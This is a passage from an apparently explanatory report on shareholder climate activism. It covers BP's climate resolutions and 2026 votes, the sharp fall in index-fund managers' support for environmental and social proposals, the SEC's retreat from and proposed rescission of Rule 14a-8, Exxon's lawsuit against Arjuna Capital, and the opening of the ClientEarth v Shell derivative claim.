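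Neither resolution contained BP's target of cutting production by 40%, and the 2019 text expressly left BP free to set and change its strategy and targets. That freedom probably helps explain why the board could recommend the resolution and why 99% of votes supported it. A judge could ask whether BP had described its strategy, and perhaps whether the directors honestly believed it was consistent with the Paris Agreement, but could not use the resolution to restore the target.

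Even so, at the April 2026 meeting BP's board asked shareholders to revoke both resolutions, which again needed 75% of the vote. According to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026), the proposal got 47.47%. Holders of another billion votes abstained, compared with 14 million on the annual accounts, but if all of them had sided with the board it would still have had only 53%. The 75% rule makes it hard for campaigners to pass a resolution, but it also makes it hard to revoke one that has passed, since a little over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep it.

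On the same day 18% voted against Manifold. Legal & General, BP's eighth-largest shareholder, had said it was "deeply concerned" about the change in climate strategy, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported him. Wilson (2026), in *BP’s AGM votes*, reads the result mainly as a protest about process, because BP had refused to put Follow This's resolution to a vote and had not properly explained why. The size of the vote is consistent with her account and doesn't show that most shareholders wanted the 2020 plan back. In May the board removed Manifold over what it called governance and conduct issues, according to CBS News' *Oil giant BP ousts recently appointed chair over governance concerns*.

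A third resolution at the meeting, from ACCR and several British pension funds, asked BP to show that its new oil and gas projects were competitive on cost, explain how it allowed for delays and overspending, and show whether exploration had created value. It won 25.85% of the vote, far short of the 75% it needed. But under Britain's corporate governance code, a company should consult shareholders and report back within six months if at least 20% vote against the board's recommendation. BP responded on 22 October, a day before the deadline. In *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline*, ACCR complains that the company acknowledged investors' concerns without providing enough information on any of the three points. As the resolution's sponsor, ACCR is not a neutral judge. It now expects answers at BP's strategy day on 15 December 2026.

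### Are the resolutions redundant, or do they micromanage?

BP argued that the older resolutions should be revoked because the law now covers what they asked for. Since 2021 British rules have required listed companies to report on climate risks in a common format, and more requirements are coming. BP's chair argued in KeyFacts Energy's *Q&A With bp Chair Albert Manifold* (2026) that investors want standardised reports to compare companies, and that requirements written for BP alone largely duplicate what it already discloses.

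This argument has some merit, because a special resolution stays in force until shareholders revoke it, even if the law around it changes. But the overlap is only partial. The investment manager Rathbones replied that the 2019 resolution ties BP's reporting to the Paris Agreement and that this link is worth keeping. The general rules require a company to report how climate change might affect its finances, which it can do fully without saying whether its next oil field is consistent with the Paris goals. BP also told shareholders that revocation would let its leaders spend more time running the business. Some of the time saved might otherwise be spent presenting the same facts twice, but if the saving is large, the resolutions must require something that the general rules do not.

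Another objection is that climate resolutions micromanage the company. Directors know more than shareholders about its projects, and they answer for the results. A 2030 target set by shareholders may commit the company to selling fields at a bad price. Manifold made a milder version of this objection when he said ACCR's resolution interfered with the board's responsibility for deciding what to disclose.

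Follow This tried to meet the objection through its wording. One of its resolutions at Shell, reproduced in PRI's *Climate Targets Resolution at ROYAL DUTCH SHELL PLC*, let the company choose its own metric. ACCR says it is asking to see how BP chooses its projects, not to choose them itself. BP had pointed out that five of the seven large projects it started up in 2025 were ahead of schedule. ACCR replied that BP had not said whether they were within budget, and that since 2015, among projects with a published start date, those accounting for 61% of spending had started late. It added that Shell already publishes comparable information on cost and delays.

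The micromanagement objection is much stronger against a resolution that sets a target than against one that asks for information. But a board can comply fully with a request for information without changing what the company does. BP published its reports under the 2019 resolution throughout the years in which it abandoned its production target.

### Do resolutions change companies?

Researchers have found clearer effects of climate resolutions on disclosure than on emissions. *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021) tracked what S&P 500 companies told CDP from 2010 to 2016. CDP is a non-profit organisation that collects environmental data by questionnaire. Companies disclosed more about their climate risks after shareholders filed environmental proposals, and the effect was larger when institutional investors had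 filed them.

Investors put much of their pressure on companies in private meetings, where there is no vote to count. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses a large asset manager's records of 2,152 requests it made to 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009 on environmental, social and governance matters. The manager recorded success in 18% of them. Over the following year, the shares of companies that agreed did about 7% better than those of similar companies, while those that refused saw no such gain. These figures suggest that private requests sometimes get companies to do what investors ask, but most of the requests had nothing to do with oil or emissions, and the asset manager decided what counted as success.

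*The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro, Kadach and colleagues, 2021) studied large listed companies in many countries. Companies in which the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes went on to emit less, and the managers focused their meetings on large emitters. The meetings may have led companies to emit less, or the managers' holdings may have grown fastest in companies that were going to emit less anyway, for instance because their industries were changing.

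All such studies have trouble with selection. Campaigners don't choose their targets at random, so the companies and proposals being compared differ in ways that also affect the outcome. Campaigners may pick a company that is already close to giving way and take credit for a change it would have made without them, or they may pick the most stubborn one and appear to have failed.

Voting records also overrepresent refusals, because a sponsor usually withdraws a resolution when the company agrees to do what it asks. In December 2018 Shell agreed with Climate Action 100+ to set short-term targets for the carbon footprint of its products and to link them to executives' pay, and Follow This then withdrew its 2019 resolution. A table of votes would have no entry for Shell in 2019, even though investors had just won one of their largest concessions from the company. It would also have no entry for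 Exxon in 2024, but in that case the sponsors withdrew after the company sued them. A researcher therefore has to know why a resolution was withdrawn to tell whether it succeeded.

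## Why did the largest index funds stop supporting climate resolutions?

BlackRock backed more than 40% of environmental and social proposals from other shareholders in the 2021 annual meeting season, when its votes helped elect three dissident directors at Exxon. In the year to June 2026, it backed one of 318. Vanguard and State Street also reduced their support.

### How far support fell

The managers publish their own figures but use different counting methods. A "proxy year" runs from July to June, so the 2026 proxy year includes the meetings of spring 2026. Blank cells mark years without a comparable figure.

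| Year | BlackRock, worldwide | Vanguard, US companies | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 40% | | Nearly 30% worldwide |
| 2022 | About 21% | 12% of 290 | |
| 2023 | 6.7% of 455 | 2% of 359 | |
| 2024 | 4% of 493 | None of 400 | About 7% in the US |
| 2025 | 7 of 358 (2%) | None of 261 | About 6% worldwide, 7% in the US |
| 2026 | 1 of 318 (0.3%) | | |

BlackRock's figures up to 2025 come from ESG Dive and Jessop's reporting for Reuters, and the last comes from BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). The figures cover proposals on "climate and natural capital" and on "company impacts on people", including employees and customers. BlackRock added Japan to the count in 2026, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable. It also counts abstentions as support, so it may have abstained even on the single proposal it counts as supported.

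Vanguard's figures, from ESG Dive and The Standard's *Vanguard joins BlackRock cuts support for shareholder items on climate social issues*, cover only US companies. State Street reports by calendar year. The Society for Corporate Governance's *State Street Reports on 2025 Stewardship Activity* (2026) gives its worldwide figures for "sustainability-related" proposals, while State Street's *Stewardship Report 2025* gives its US figures for environmental and social proposals.

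None of these counts covers climate alone, but BlackRock's 2025 figures can be broken down by topic. It backed two of 129 climate and nature proposals and five of 229 people-related ones, so support was about equally low for both groups.

Other shareholders also reduced their support, though not as much. Stewart's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), a study for the research firm Morningstar, shows that average support for environmental and social resolutions at large and medium-sized American companies fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) gives an average of 11.8% across US companies for 2026. The same report gives two figures for 2025, 14.3% and 12.8%, so the size of the latest fall is uncertain.

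A third of the 2026 proposals came from conservative activists who want companies to do less about sustainability, and these won 1.2% support on average. Average support for the rest rose slightly, from 16.8% to 18.0%, on fewer than 100 resolutions. Excluding the conservative proposals barely changes BlackRock's record. It opposed all 61 of those it voted on in 2026, and supported at most one of the other 257 proposals.

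BlackRock prefers to cite the median, which makes other investors look closer to its own position. By its count, the median American environmental or social proposal won 6.7% of the vote in 2026. But if a third of the proposals won only about 1%, then about three-quarters of the others won more than 6.7%.

### What a 20% block does to a vote

Suppose all shares are voted and a resolution gets exactly 50% support, including 20 percentage points from a block of managers. If the block switches sides, support drops to 30%. To win a majority, the sponsor then needs more than 50 of the remaining 80 points, or more than 62.5% of the other shareholders' votes.

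The effect is usually larger because many individual investors don't vote, while the big managers nearly always do. About two-thirds of shares were voted in Exxon's 2021 election. At that turnout, a block with 20% of the shares casts 30% of the votes. If it switched from supporting a resolution to opposing it, support would fall from 50% to 20%, and the sponsor would then need about 71% of the other votes to reach a majority.

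Even so, other investors must also have changed their votes, because the three managers can't account for the whole decline. Support for Follow This's resolutions at Chevron fell from 61% in 2021 to 10% in 2023, a drop of 51 points. If the managers cast about 30% of the votes there and all three switched, that would explain only about 30 of those points.

### Did the proposals get worse?

The managers usually say that the proposals changed. BusinessGreen reported that BlackRock complained American proposals were becoming too prescriptive, when its support there had already fallen below a quarter. In 2023, Vanguard blamed a growing number of proposals and better company disclosure, which it said made many of them unnecessary. Dojan's *Vanguard rejects all 400 ESG shareholder proposals in 2024 proxy year* reports that Vanguard called that year's proposals overly prescriptive or said they did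 not address financially material risks.

The increase in proposals alone can't explain the drop in Vanguard's support. It supported about 35 of 290 proposals in 2022, or about 12%. If the same 290 had returned in 2023 along with 69 new ones that Vanguard opposed, its support would have dropped to just under 10%. Instead it dropped to 2%, or about seven proposals.

BlackRock's reasons for voting no provide a second check. It judged 28% of the proposals it rejected in 2024 too prescriptive, and the share was still 28% in both 2025 and 2026. Its support fell from 4% to 0.3% over those years, when the proposals were apparently no more prescriptive by its own standard. (These figures start after the steepest fall, so they can't rule out a change in 2022.)

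Better disclosure by companies is harder to rule out as an explanation. BlackRock's most common objection is that a company already has a process for dealing with the risk, and that will be true more often as companies publish more. But other shareholders read the same disclosures and still gave ordinary proposals 18% support on average in 2026. Support at Chevron also fell sharply in 2023 for a resolution almost identical to the one Follow This had filed a year earlier.

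### Oil prices

Rising energy prices could explain why the decline began. BlackRock's support halved in the 2022 proxy year, and most of that year's meetings took place after Russia invaded Ukraine in February. With oil profits high and governments wanting more fuel, investors concerned only with returns had less reason to press for a faster transition.

High oil prices may have weakened the case for climate resolutions, but they explain the later decline in support less well. Oil was well below its 2022 peak by 2023, yet support kept falling. The managers also stopped supporting proposals unrelated to energy, which oil prices can't explain. In 2026, for example, BlackRock opposed one asking Lowe's, the home improvement chain, to report on risks to its customers' data privacy.

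### Political and legal pressure

American politicians began to act just before the decline. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) recounts that Texas passed a law in 2021 barring state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. The state blacklisted BlackRock and took it off the list only in 2025. BlackRock has since courted Texas, including with a $30 million gift to train electricians, and its support for environmental and social proposals has continued to fall.

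The best-known legal attack came later, in November 2024, when Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street under antitrust law. All three firms own large stakes in American coal producers, and the states allege that the firms used those stakes together to make the producers cut output, and so raised energy prices. Competing companies would break antitrust law if they agreed to produce less, and the states say that the producers' common shareholders achieved the same thing. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the suit.

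*Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (Singer, 2026) reports that Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million. Vanguard promised not to use its shares to direct companies' strategies, pressure them by threatening to sell, nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals. It will also give the states documents and witnesses for their case against the other two defendants. These terms don't plainly forbid Vanguard from voting for someone else's climate resolution, but a vote to make a company produce less might be hard to reconcile with the promise about strategy.

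BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the states' coal suit. In May they argued that the chain from their investments to household electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). The judge accepted part of their case. A ruling reported on 2 November narrowed the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska pursue claims for their residents who buy electricity (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). The next day Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, was elected attorney general of Texas, which leads the case (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He could reconsider Texas's role, but the other states could continue without it.

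New guidance from SEC staff in February 2025 affected the managers' private meetings with companies. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed American company must report the stake. A passive holder can use a short form, Schedule 13G, but one that may be trying to influence control must file the longer Schedule 13D and update it more often. The staff said that a holder could lose the right to use the short form if it pressed a company to make a specific change and tied its votes for directors, even implicitly, to the company's response. Filing the long form would be a serious burden for a manager that owns more than 5% of thousands of companies.

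The guidance lets managers vote for any resolution, but it discourages them from threatening to vote against directors who ignore an advisory one. State Street has now added limits on meetings with American companies to its policy, and Georgeson, a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, concludes that the companies must set the agenda.

The managers also left investor coalitions. State Street quit Climate Action 100+ in February 2024, when BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. Vanguard had never joined. Vanguard did belong to the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members pledged to manage money in line with net-zero emissions by 2050, but left in December 2022. BlackRock left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its work a few days later. Membership had done little to constrain votes. BlackRock was still a member of the initiative in mid-2024,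 when it was supporting 4% of environmental and social proposals.

Politicians have also pressured proxy advisers, the firms that advise investors how to vote. In December 2025 a White House order attacked their "substantial power to advance and prioritize radical politically-motivated agendas". J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo then reduced their reliance on proxy advisers, but Morningstar found that in 2026 the recent changes had mostly affected the number of resolutions, not the support they received. The order can't explain much of the collapse in index-fund managers' support, which happened earlier, and BlackRock says it doesn't follow any adviser's recommendations.

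The antitrust suit, the SEC guidance and the White House order all came after BlackRock's support for climate resolutions had fallen to 4% and Vanguard's to zero. They may help to keep support low, but they can't have caused the main drop. The Texas law and the hostility that followed it came early enough to have contributed to it.

### Why a little pressure was enough

Index-fund managers gain very little from improving the companies they own. Suppose one holds $10 billion of an oil company's shares and charges its clients 0.05% a year. If it persuades the company to make a change that raises the share price by 1%, its clients gain $100 million, but its fees rise by only $50,000 a year. Rival index funds holding the same shares gain just as much without spending anything.

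That leaves the funds little reason to pay for careful work on each resolution. BlackRock's team, with more than 60 people, is one of the largest in the business. In the 2026 proxy year it voted on 154,110 proposals at over 12,000 companies, or roughly 2,500 proposals per person.

These incentives were just as weak in 2021, so they can't explain the fall in support by themselves, but they help explain why political pressure worked. A manager that earns almost nothing by supporting a climate resolution will avoid doing so if the vote might lose it a state's business or attract a lawsuit. The most likely explanation is therefore political pressure on firms with little to gain by resisting, with high oil prices making it easier to withdraw support in 2022.

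State Street doesn't fit this account neatly. It faced the same suit and guidance but still backed 7% of American proposals in 2025, including more on workers' health and safety. According to *State Street Reports on 2024 Stewardship Activity* (Morrison, 2025), the firm says its approach hasn't changed.

### Letting clients choose

All three managers now let some clients decide how the manager votes their part of the shares. The client usually picks a ready-made voting policy, and the manager applies it. BlackRock started its programme in January 2022. By June 2026, the programme was open to clients with $3.96 trillion of the $8.79 trillion in BlackRock's index funds and accounts. Clients with about $923 billion had used it, or 23% of the eligible money and 10.5% of the total.

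In 2023 Vanguard began a pilot program that gives investors a say in how their funds vote, and by 2025 it had extended the program to 12 American funds (Vanguard 2025). Its settlement with the states requires it to offer this choice to investors in funds holding at least half the assets of the US equity funds it advises. More than 80 institutional clients have taken part in State Street's program (State Street's *Investment Management*).

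This has so far shifted few votes. BlackRock held 6.7% of Exxon in 2021. If clients had controlled the votes on 10.5% of that stake, they would have voted about 0.7% of Exxon's shares, and not all of them would have chosen a policy favourable to climate resolutions. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who brought the antitrust suit, welcomed Vanguard's wider offer because it would let customers put profit ahead of environmental goals.

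BlackRock runs a separate climate voting programme for funds with explicit climate objectives, covering $208 billion. BlackRock's headline figures exclude those votes and votes that clients direct themselves.

### Whose financial interests?

The managers say they vote only in their clients' long-term financial interests, as the law requires of anyone who manages other people's money. Vanguard (2026) adds that boards should decide strategy and elected officials should decide public policy. BlackRock says it rejects proposals that try to micromanage a company or would not increase its long-term value.

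Its record partly supports this. It backed 13% of governance proposals in 2026, including one for simple majority voting at Starbucks that won about 98%, so it sometimes votes against boards. It also uses other votes to press for climate information. In 2025 it declined to approve the board's work over the past year at Eregli, a Turkish steelmaker, because the company had disclosed too little about how it was handling climate risk. It gave its approval a year later, after Eregli had published more.

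At BP in April 2026, BlackRock opposed the ACCR resolution on the cost of new projects, saying it went beyond normal disclosure and partly repeated what BP already published. But BlackRock abstained on BP's proposal to revoke BP's two older climate resolutions, because it couldn't tell how revoking them would affect the company's reporting.

Critics respond that the managers have measured financial value too narrowly. BlackRock considers whether a proposal addresses a risk to the company itself, but not the harm to its clients' other holdings that Engine No. 1 stressed in 2021.

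The reply is that nobody can calculate those effects reliably for a single vote. Following the critics' argument would also be legally risky, because a manager that asked coal companies to earn less for the sake of its other holdings would come close to doing what the states accuse it of.

Some investors outside the big three have kept pressing, including those that co-filed the 2026 resolutions at BP and Shell. Others have moved their money. In 2025 The People's Pension, a large British scheme, withdrew about £28 billion from State Street, and the Dutch health workers' fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock. PFZW's withdrawal was large for a pension fund but only about 0.1% of the more than $15 trillion BlackRock manages. New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, urged the city's pension funds to look for a replacement for BlackRock. According to IR Impact's *A material focus*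 (2026), BlackRock's new guidelines suggest it is more willing to vote against companies that still disclose too little after repeated meetings, though it keeps its emphasis on financial value.

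## Who decides whether a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot?

Since 1942, Rule 14a-8 and its predecessor have governed which shareholder proposals reach the ballot in the United States. For decades, SEC staff settled most disputes over whether a company could exclude a proposal. The staff reduced their role in November 2025 and stopped settling disputes altogether in August 2026. A month later, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule.

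### How a proposal gets in

A shareholder can submit a proposal after holding at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each person can submit only one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words. The company normally has to receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the date it sent out the previous year's voting materials.

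The company must then print the proposal unless it can show that one of 13 grounds for exclusion applies. To leave the proposal out, it must send its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files its final voting materials.

The most contested ground for excluding a proposal is "ordinary business", which covers matters that managers deal with day to day, such as which suppliers to use. Proposals on significant social issues are an exception, but a company can still exclude them if they micromanage it. Climate resolutions usually raise a significant issue, so disputes tend to be about how much detail they prescribe.

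A company may also exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as earlier ones if the most recent vote took place within the past three calendar years and support fell below a set threshold. The threshold rises with the number of votes on the subject in the past five years, and the SEC raised it for meetings from 2022.

| Votes in the past five years | Support needed in the latest vote, before 2022 | Support needed since 2022 |
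|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 5% |
| Two | 6% | 15% |
| Three or more | 10% | 25% |

Follow This's resolution at Exxon won 28% of the vote in 2022, well above the 5% it needed to be resubmitted. In 2023 it won 11%, short of the 15% required on a second vote, so Exxon could exclude similar proposals until the end of 2026. Under the old thresholds, 11% would have been enough. Support in earlier years doesn't count, so a 61% majority at Chevron in 2021 did not keep similar proposals eligible once support had fallen to 10% in 2023.

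These thresholds give index-fund managers influence over future ballots too. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about 31% of the votes in Exxon's 2021 board election. With that share, their joint support alone would carry any proposal over all three thresholds. If they all opposed a proposal, it would need about 22% of the other votes to reach 15%, and about 36% to reach 25%.

Until 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, which said that staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letters weren't binding, but companies and shareholders generally accepted them. Staff handled well over 100 requests a year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). Lawsuits over exclusions were much rarer, with fewer than 30 in 50 years, according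 to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026).

The staff published their interpretation of the rule in bulletins, and it changed with the administration. In November 2021 they said that a proposal could raise a significant social issue even if the issue wasn't especially important to the company receiving it, and that asking for targets or timelines was not automatically micromanagement. In a February 2025 bulletin they withdrew this guidance, went back to asking whether the issue was significant to the particular company, and revived their earlier, stricter guidance on micromanagement.

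### Exxon sues its shareholders

In January 2024 Exxon bypassed the SEC staff and asked a federal judge in Texas to declare that it could exclude a proposal from Follow This and Arjuna Capital, a small American wealth manager. The two investors wanted Exxon to speed up its emission cuts across all three scopes. Exxon argued that the proposal micromanaged its ordinary business and that the earlier votes had fallen short of the resubmission thresholds.

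The numbers strongly supported the second argument. Exxon still had to show that the new proposal dealt with substantially the same subject as the old ones, but SEC staff might well have agreed. Exxon therefore probably wanted more than to keep one proposal off one ballot. The staff were less likely to accept the micromanagement argument, because the 2021 bulletin was still in force. Exxon complained that the staff weren't applying the rule as written, and that activists with small holdings were using it to pursue an agenda at other investors' expense.

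Follow This and Arjuna withdrew the proposal, promised not to refile it and said the case was moot, meaning there was no dispute left to decide. Exxon refused to drop the case. Under American law, a defendant who stops the conduct at issue makes a case moot only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct won't resume, as the law blog Cooley PubCo explains. In May the judge dismissed the claim against Follow This, a Dutch association, because the court lacked jurisdiction over it, but he allowed the case against Arjuna to continue.

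Arjuna then promised, unconditionally and irrevocably, never again to submit a proposal on greenhouse gases or climate change to Exxon's shareholders. On 17 June 2024 the judge dismissed the case as moot, because federal courts can decide only live disputes and Arjuna's promise had ended this one. The possibility that like-minded investors would file similar proposals was too speculative to count as a live dispute.

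The judge therefore never ruled on whether Exxon could have excluded the proposal. He sympathised with the company, said the SEC was behind on the issue, and mocked Arjuna for backing down so quickly. He also wondered whether Exxon was really fighting the SEC, and said that if so, Arjuna's promise was a "gut-punch".

Exxon got no precedent from the case, but Arjuna's promise gave it more than a no-action letter could have. A letter would have let Exxon exclude one proposal from one year's ballot, whereas the promise covers every future climate proposal Arjuna might make at Exxon. The case also showed other small investors that a proposal costing almost nothing to file could lead to an expensive lawsuit, even if they withdrew it.

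CalPERS, the large Californian public pension fund, announced that it would vote against all twelve Exxon directors because the suit threatened shareholders' rights. Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed the lead independent director. Shareholders re-elected the whole board.

It is hard to tell how many proposals the suit deterred. Follow This has had no proposal on the ballot at Exxon or Chevron since 2023, but under the resubmission thresholds both companies could have excluded similar proposals until the end of 2026 anyway.

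### The staff stop answering

In November 2025 SEC staff said they would not review most requests to exclude proposals from 2026 ballots, citing a backlog after a government shutdown. If a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for an exclusion, the staff would still send a letter saying they did not object, based only on that declaration. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares this to a rubber stamp. The Democratic commissioner Caroline Crenshaw said the policy gave companies "a hall pass to do whatever they want" (Grogan-Fenn, 2025, *SEC Hands Companies Power to Exclude Shareholder Proposals, Sparking Investor Backlash*). The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other investors, had long regarded the staff as a fair arbiter. It told the SEC in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* that the change could weaken an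 important shareholder right.

According to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025), the staff would still consider one ground for exclusion, that a proposal was not a proper subject for shareholders under state law. This ground was rarely used, but the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had recently supported it. If advisory proposals were improper under state law, companies could exclude nearly all of them. But the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) notes that no company asked for a reply on that ground during the season.

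Companies did not respond by excluding many more proposals. According to A&O Shearman, 63.5% of proposals submitted for 2026 went to a vote, compared with 60% in 2025. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* reports 155 exclusions by mid-April, down from 197 a year earlier. Exclusions fell by 21%, but the number of proposals also fell by about 20%, so the chance of exclusion hardly changed.

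The larger change was in what shareholders filed. Environmental proposals fell by about a third, from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman suggests that shareholders may have moved to subjects that companies could less easily exclude. That is plausible, but the decline began before the November announcement. The research firm Minerva Analytics found that American proposals fell by 28% in the 2025 season.

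Shareholders then filed six lawsuits over proposals excluded from 2026 ballots. New York City pension funds sued AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity data, and nine days later the company agreed to include it. PepsiCo settled with an animal rights campaigner a day after she sued. Other cases concerned political spending at Axon, deforestation at BJ's Wholesale Club, and whether the insurer Chubb could recover climate-related losses from those responsible. By late November, three of the six had settled, one had gone in the shareholder's favour and two had essentially gone in the companies' favour, though one of those was still pending.

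The quick settlements are weak evidence about whether the exclusions were lawful. A company has to finish its voting materials on schedule, so it may find it easier to print a proposal and ask shareholders to reject it than to spend weeks in court. That gives some bargaining power to shareholders who can afford to sue. Arjuna, a small firm, had been in the opposite position when one of the world's largest companies sued it.

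Atkins was pleased with the season, saying the world had not ended. He compared no-action letters to training wheels that companies and shareholders no longer needed. On 14 August 2026, SEC staff stopped replying to companies' notices that they would exclude a proposal, so they no longer send even letters saying they do not object. Companies must still notify the SEC, but a shareholder who disagrees with an exclusion can now get a ruling only from a court.

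### The proposal to abolish the rule

The SEC's main argument for abolishing Rule 14a-8 is that it never had the authority to adopt the rule. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how people solicit proxies "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC now says Section 14(a) allows it to prohibit false statements and require disclosure, but not to decide what shareholders may vote on. It would leave that question to state law and companies' governing documents.

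This is a sharp change of position. Investors point out in their *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the SEC has repeatedly affirmed its authority over the rule. A&O Shearman notes that if the rule is unlawful now, it has presumably been unlawful for decades.

Older court decisions support both sides. In *SEC v. Transamerica* (1947), a federal appeals court enforced the predecessor rule against a company that had refused to put a shareholder's proposals to a vote. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), another appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights and read Section 14(a) as mainly concerned with disclosure. That case concerned a different rule, but its reasoning supports the SEC's current view. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of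 an unclear statute, so neither the SEC's old view nor its new one gets special weight.

The SEC also argues on policy grounds that proposals have become numerous and expensive for companies to handle, and rarely win a majority. Shareholders withdraw many proposals before a vote, which the SEC treats as a sign that they use the rule to gain leverage in private talks. They do gain leverage, but it can produce results that investors value, such as Shell's 2018 agreement with Climate Action 100+ in Britain. The lack of majorities is also weak evidence against the proposals, since an advisory vote can inform a board even when the proposal fails.

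Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, rejects narrower reforms, such as raising the ownership thresholds or redefining ordinary business, because the SEC would still be making decisions that he thinks belong to the states. ESG Dive reported that the investor coalition behind the petition argues that outright rescission "would upset a longstanding balance between investors and their companies". Others who sent comments to the SEC warned that rescission might lead shareholders to sue companies more often, according to Corso (2026), in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*.

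The comment period closed on 20 November 2026. Opponents then turned to Congress, and on 1 December McRitchie published talking points for meetings with its members (*Lobby Day*, 2026). Because the SEC now has only Republican commissioners, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects it to approve the change, perhaps with adjustments, and thinks lawsuits may follow (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). A&O Shearman doubts that a final decision would affect the 2027 proxy season. Companies must follow Rule 14a-8 until the SEC acts.

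### What would remain under state law

If the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8, shareholders would mostly have to rely on companies' advance-notice bylaws, which set deadlines and list the information a shareholder must provide. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that these bylaws don't require the company to print the proposal. The SEC thinks electronic delivery has made it more practical for shareholders to send out their own voting materials, although that would still cost much more than submitting a proposal to the company.

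It is also unclear whether shareholders would have a right to put an advisory proposal to a vote. The corporate law of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, doesn't directly address this, according to National Law Review (2026). Delaware could pass a law or leave the matter to companies and courts, and other states could choose differently.

The SEC's proposed change to Rule 14a-4 would make separate campaigns harder to win. Suppose investors vote 60 shares on the company's card, which omits the proposal, and 40 on the shareholder's card, all in favour. Currently, if the shareholder has canvassed enough investors, the company can't use its 60 proxies to vote on the proposal. If only votes cast count, the proposal passes by 40 to 0. Under the amendment, the company could describe the proposal briefly in its voting materials and vote the 60 shares against it, except where investors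 had ticked a box to prevent this. The proposal would fail unless investors ticked the box for more than 20 of those shares.

Campaigners could still get around this by sending out their own voting card. Since the rules changed after the Exxon contest, that card can list all the company's candidates alongside the proposal. Investors who want to vote on everything would have a reason to use it, and the company might decide to print the proposal after all.

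Texas already lets some companies restrict who can submit a proposal. A 2025 law covers listed Texas corporations that have their main office in the state or are listed on a Texas exchange. They can require anyone who submits a proposal to own at least $1 million of their voting shares, or 3% of them, from six months before the shareholders' meeting until it ends, and to canvass holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The $1 million requirement is 500 times the lowest federal threshold. The canvassing requirement could be a bigger obstacle at a company like Exxon. Individual investors held about 47% of its shares in 2021, so a campaigner who wrote to every institution would still have had to contact many individuals to reach 67%.

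While Rule 14a-8 is in force, shareholders who meet its lower thresholds can argue that it overrides the Texas limits. Rescinding the rule would remove that argument. Companies can choose where to incorporate, and Tesla has already moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Exxon has its headquarters in Texas but was a New Jersey corporation when it sued Arjuna. It could use the Texas limits only by incorporating in Texas and choosing to adopt them.

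Exxon has also found a way to collect more votes for its board. In September 2025 SEC staff cleared its plan to let individual investors give a standing instruction, which they can cancel at any time, to vote their shares as the board recommends. Exxon presents the programme as a way to hear from individuals, most of whom don't vote. But the programme only lets them follow the board's recommendations, whereas those run by the big index-fund managers let clients choose between voting policies.

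Even a modest number of these instructions could affect a close result. Suppose investors holding 67% of a company's shares vote, and those holding 18% support a climate resolution, giving it about 27% of the votes cast. If the programme adds votes against the resolution from another 10% of shares, whose owners would not otherwise have voted, support falls to about 23%, although nobody has changed their mind. Under the current rule, a third vote at that level would let the company keep similar proposals off the ballot for the next three years.

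## Can shareholders sue directors over a weak climate plan?

A shareholder who can't win a vote, or can't get one held, can try to sue the directors. The environmental law group ClientEarth tried this at Shell in February 2023, arguing that the board had promised a net-zero business by 2050 without adopting a plan that could achieve this. The suit was the first anywhere to try to hold directors personally liable for mismanaging climate risk, according to ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023).

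In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), Mr Justice Trower refused to let the claim continue on 12 May, after reading the papers. ClientEarth asked for a hearing, and on 24 July he dismissed the claim in a second judgment with the same title.

### Two stages before a trial

Directors normally decide whether their company sues anyone, which is a problem if they harmed it themselves. A derivative claim lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf instead, though the shareholder benefits only through the value of its shares.

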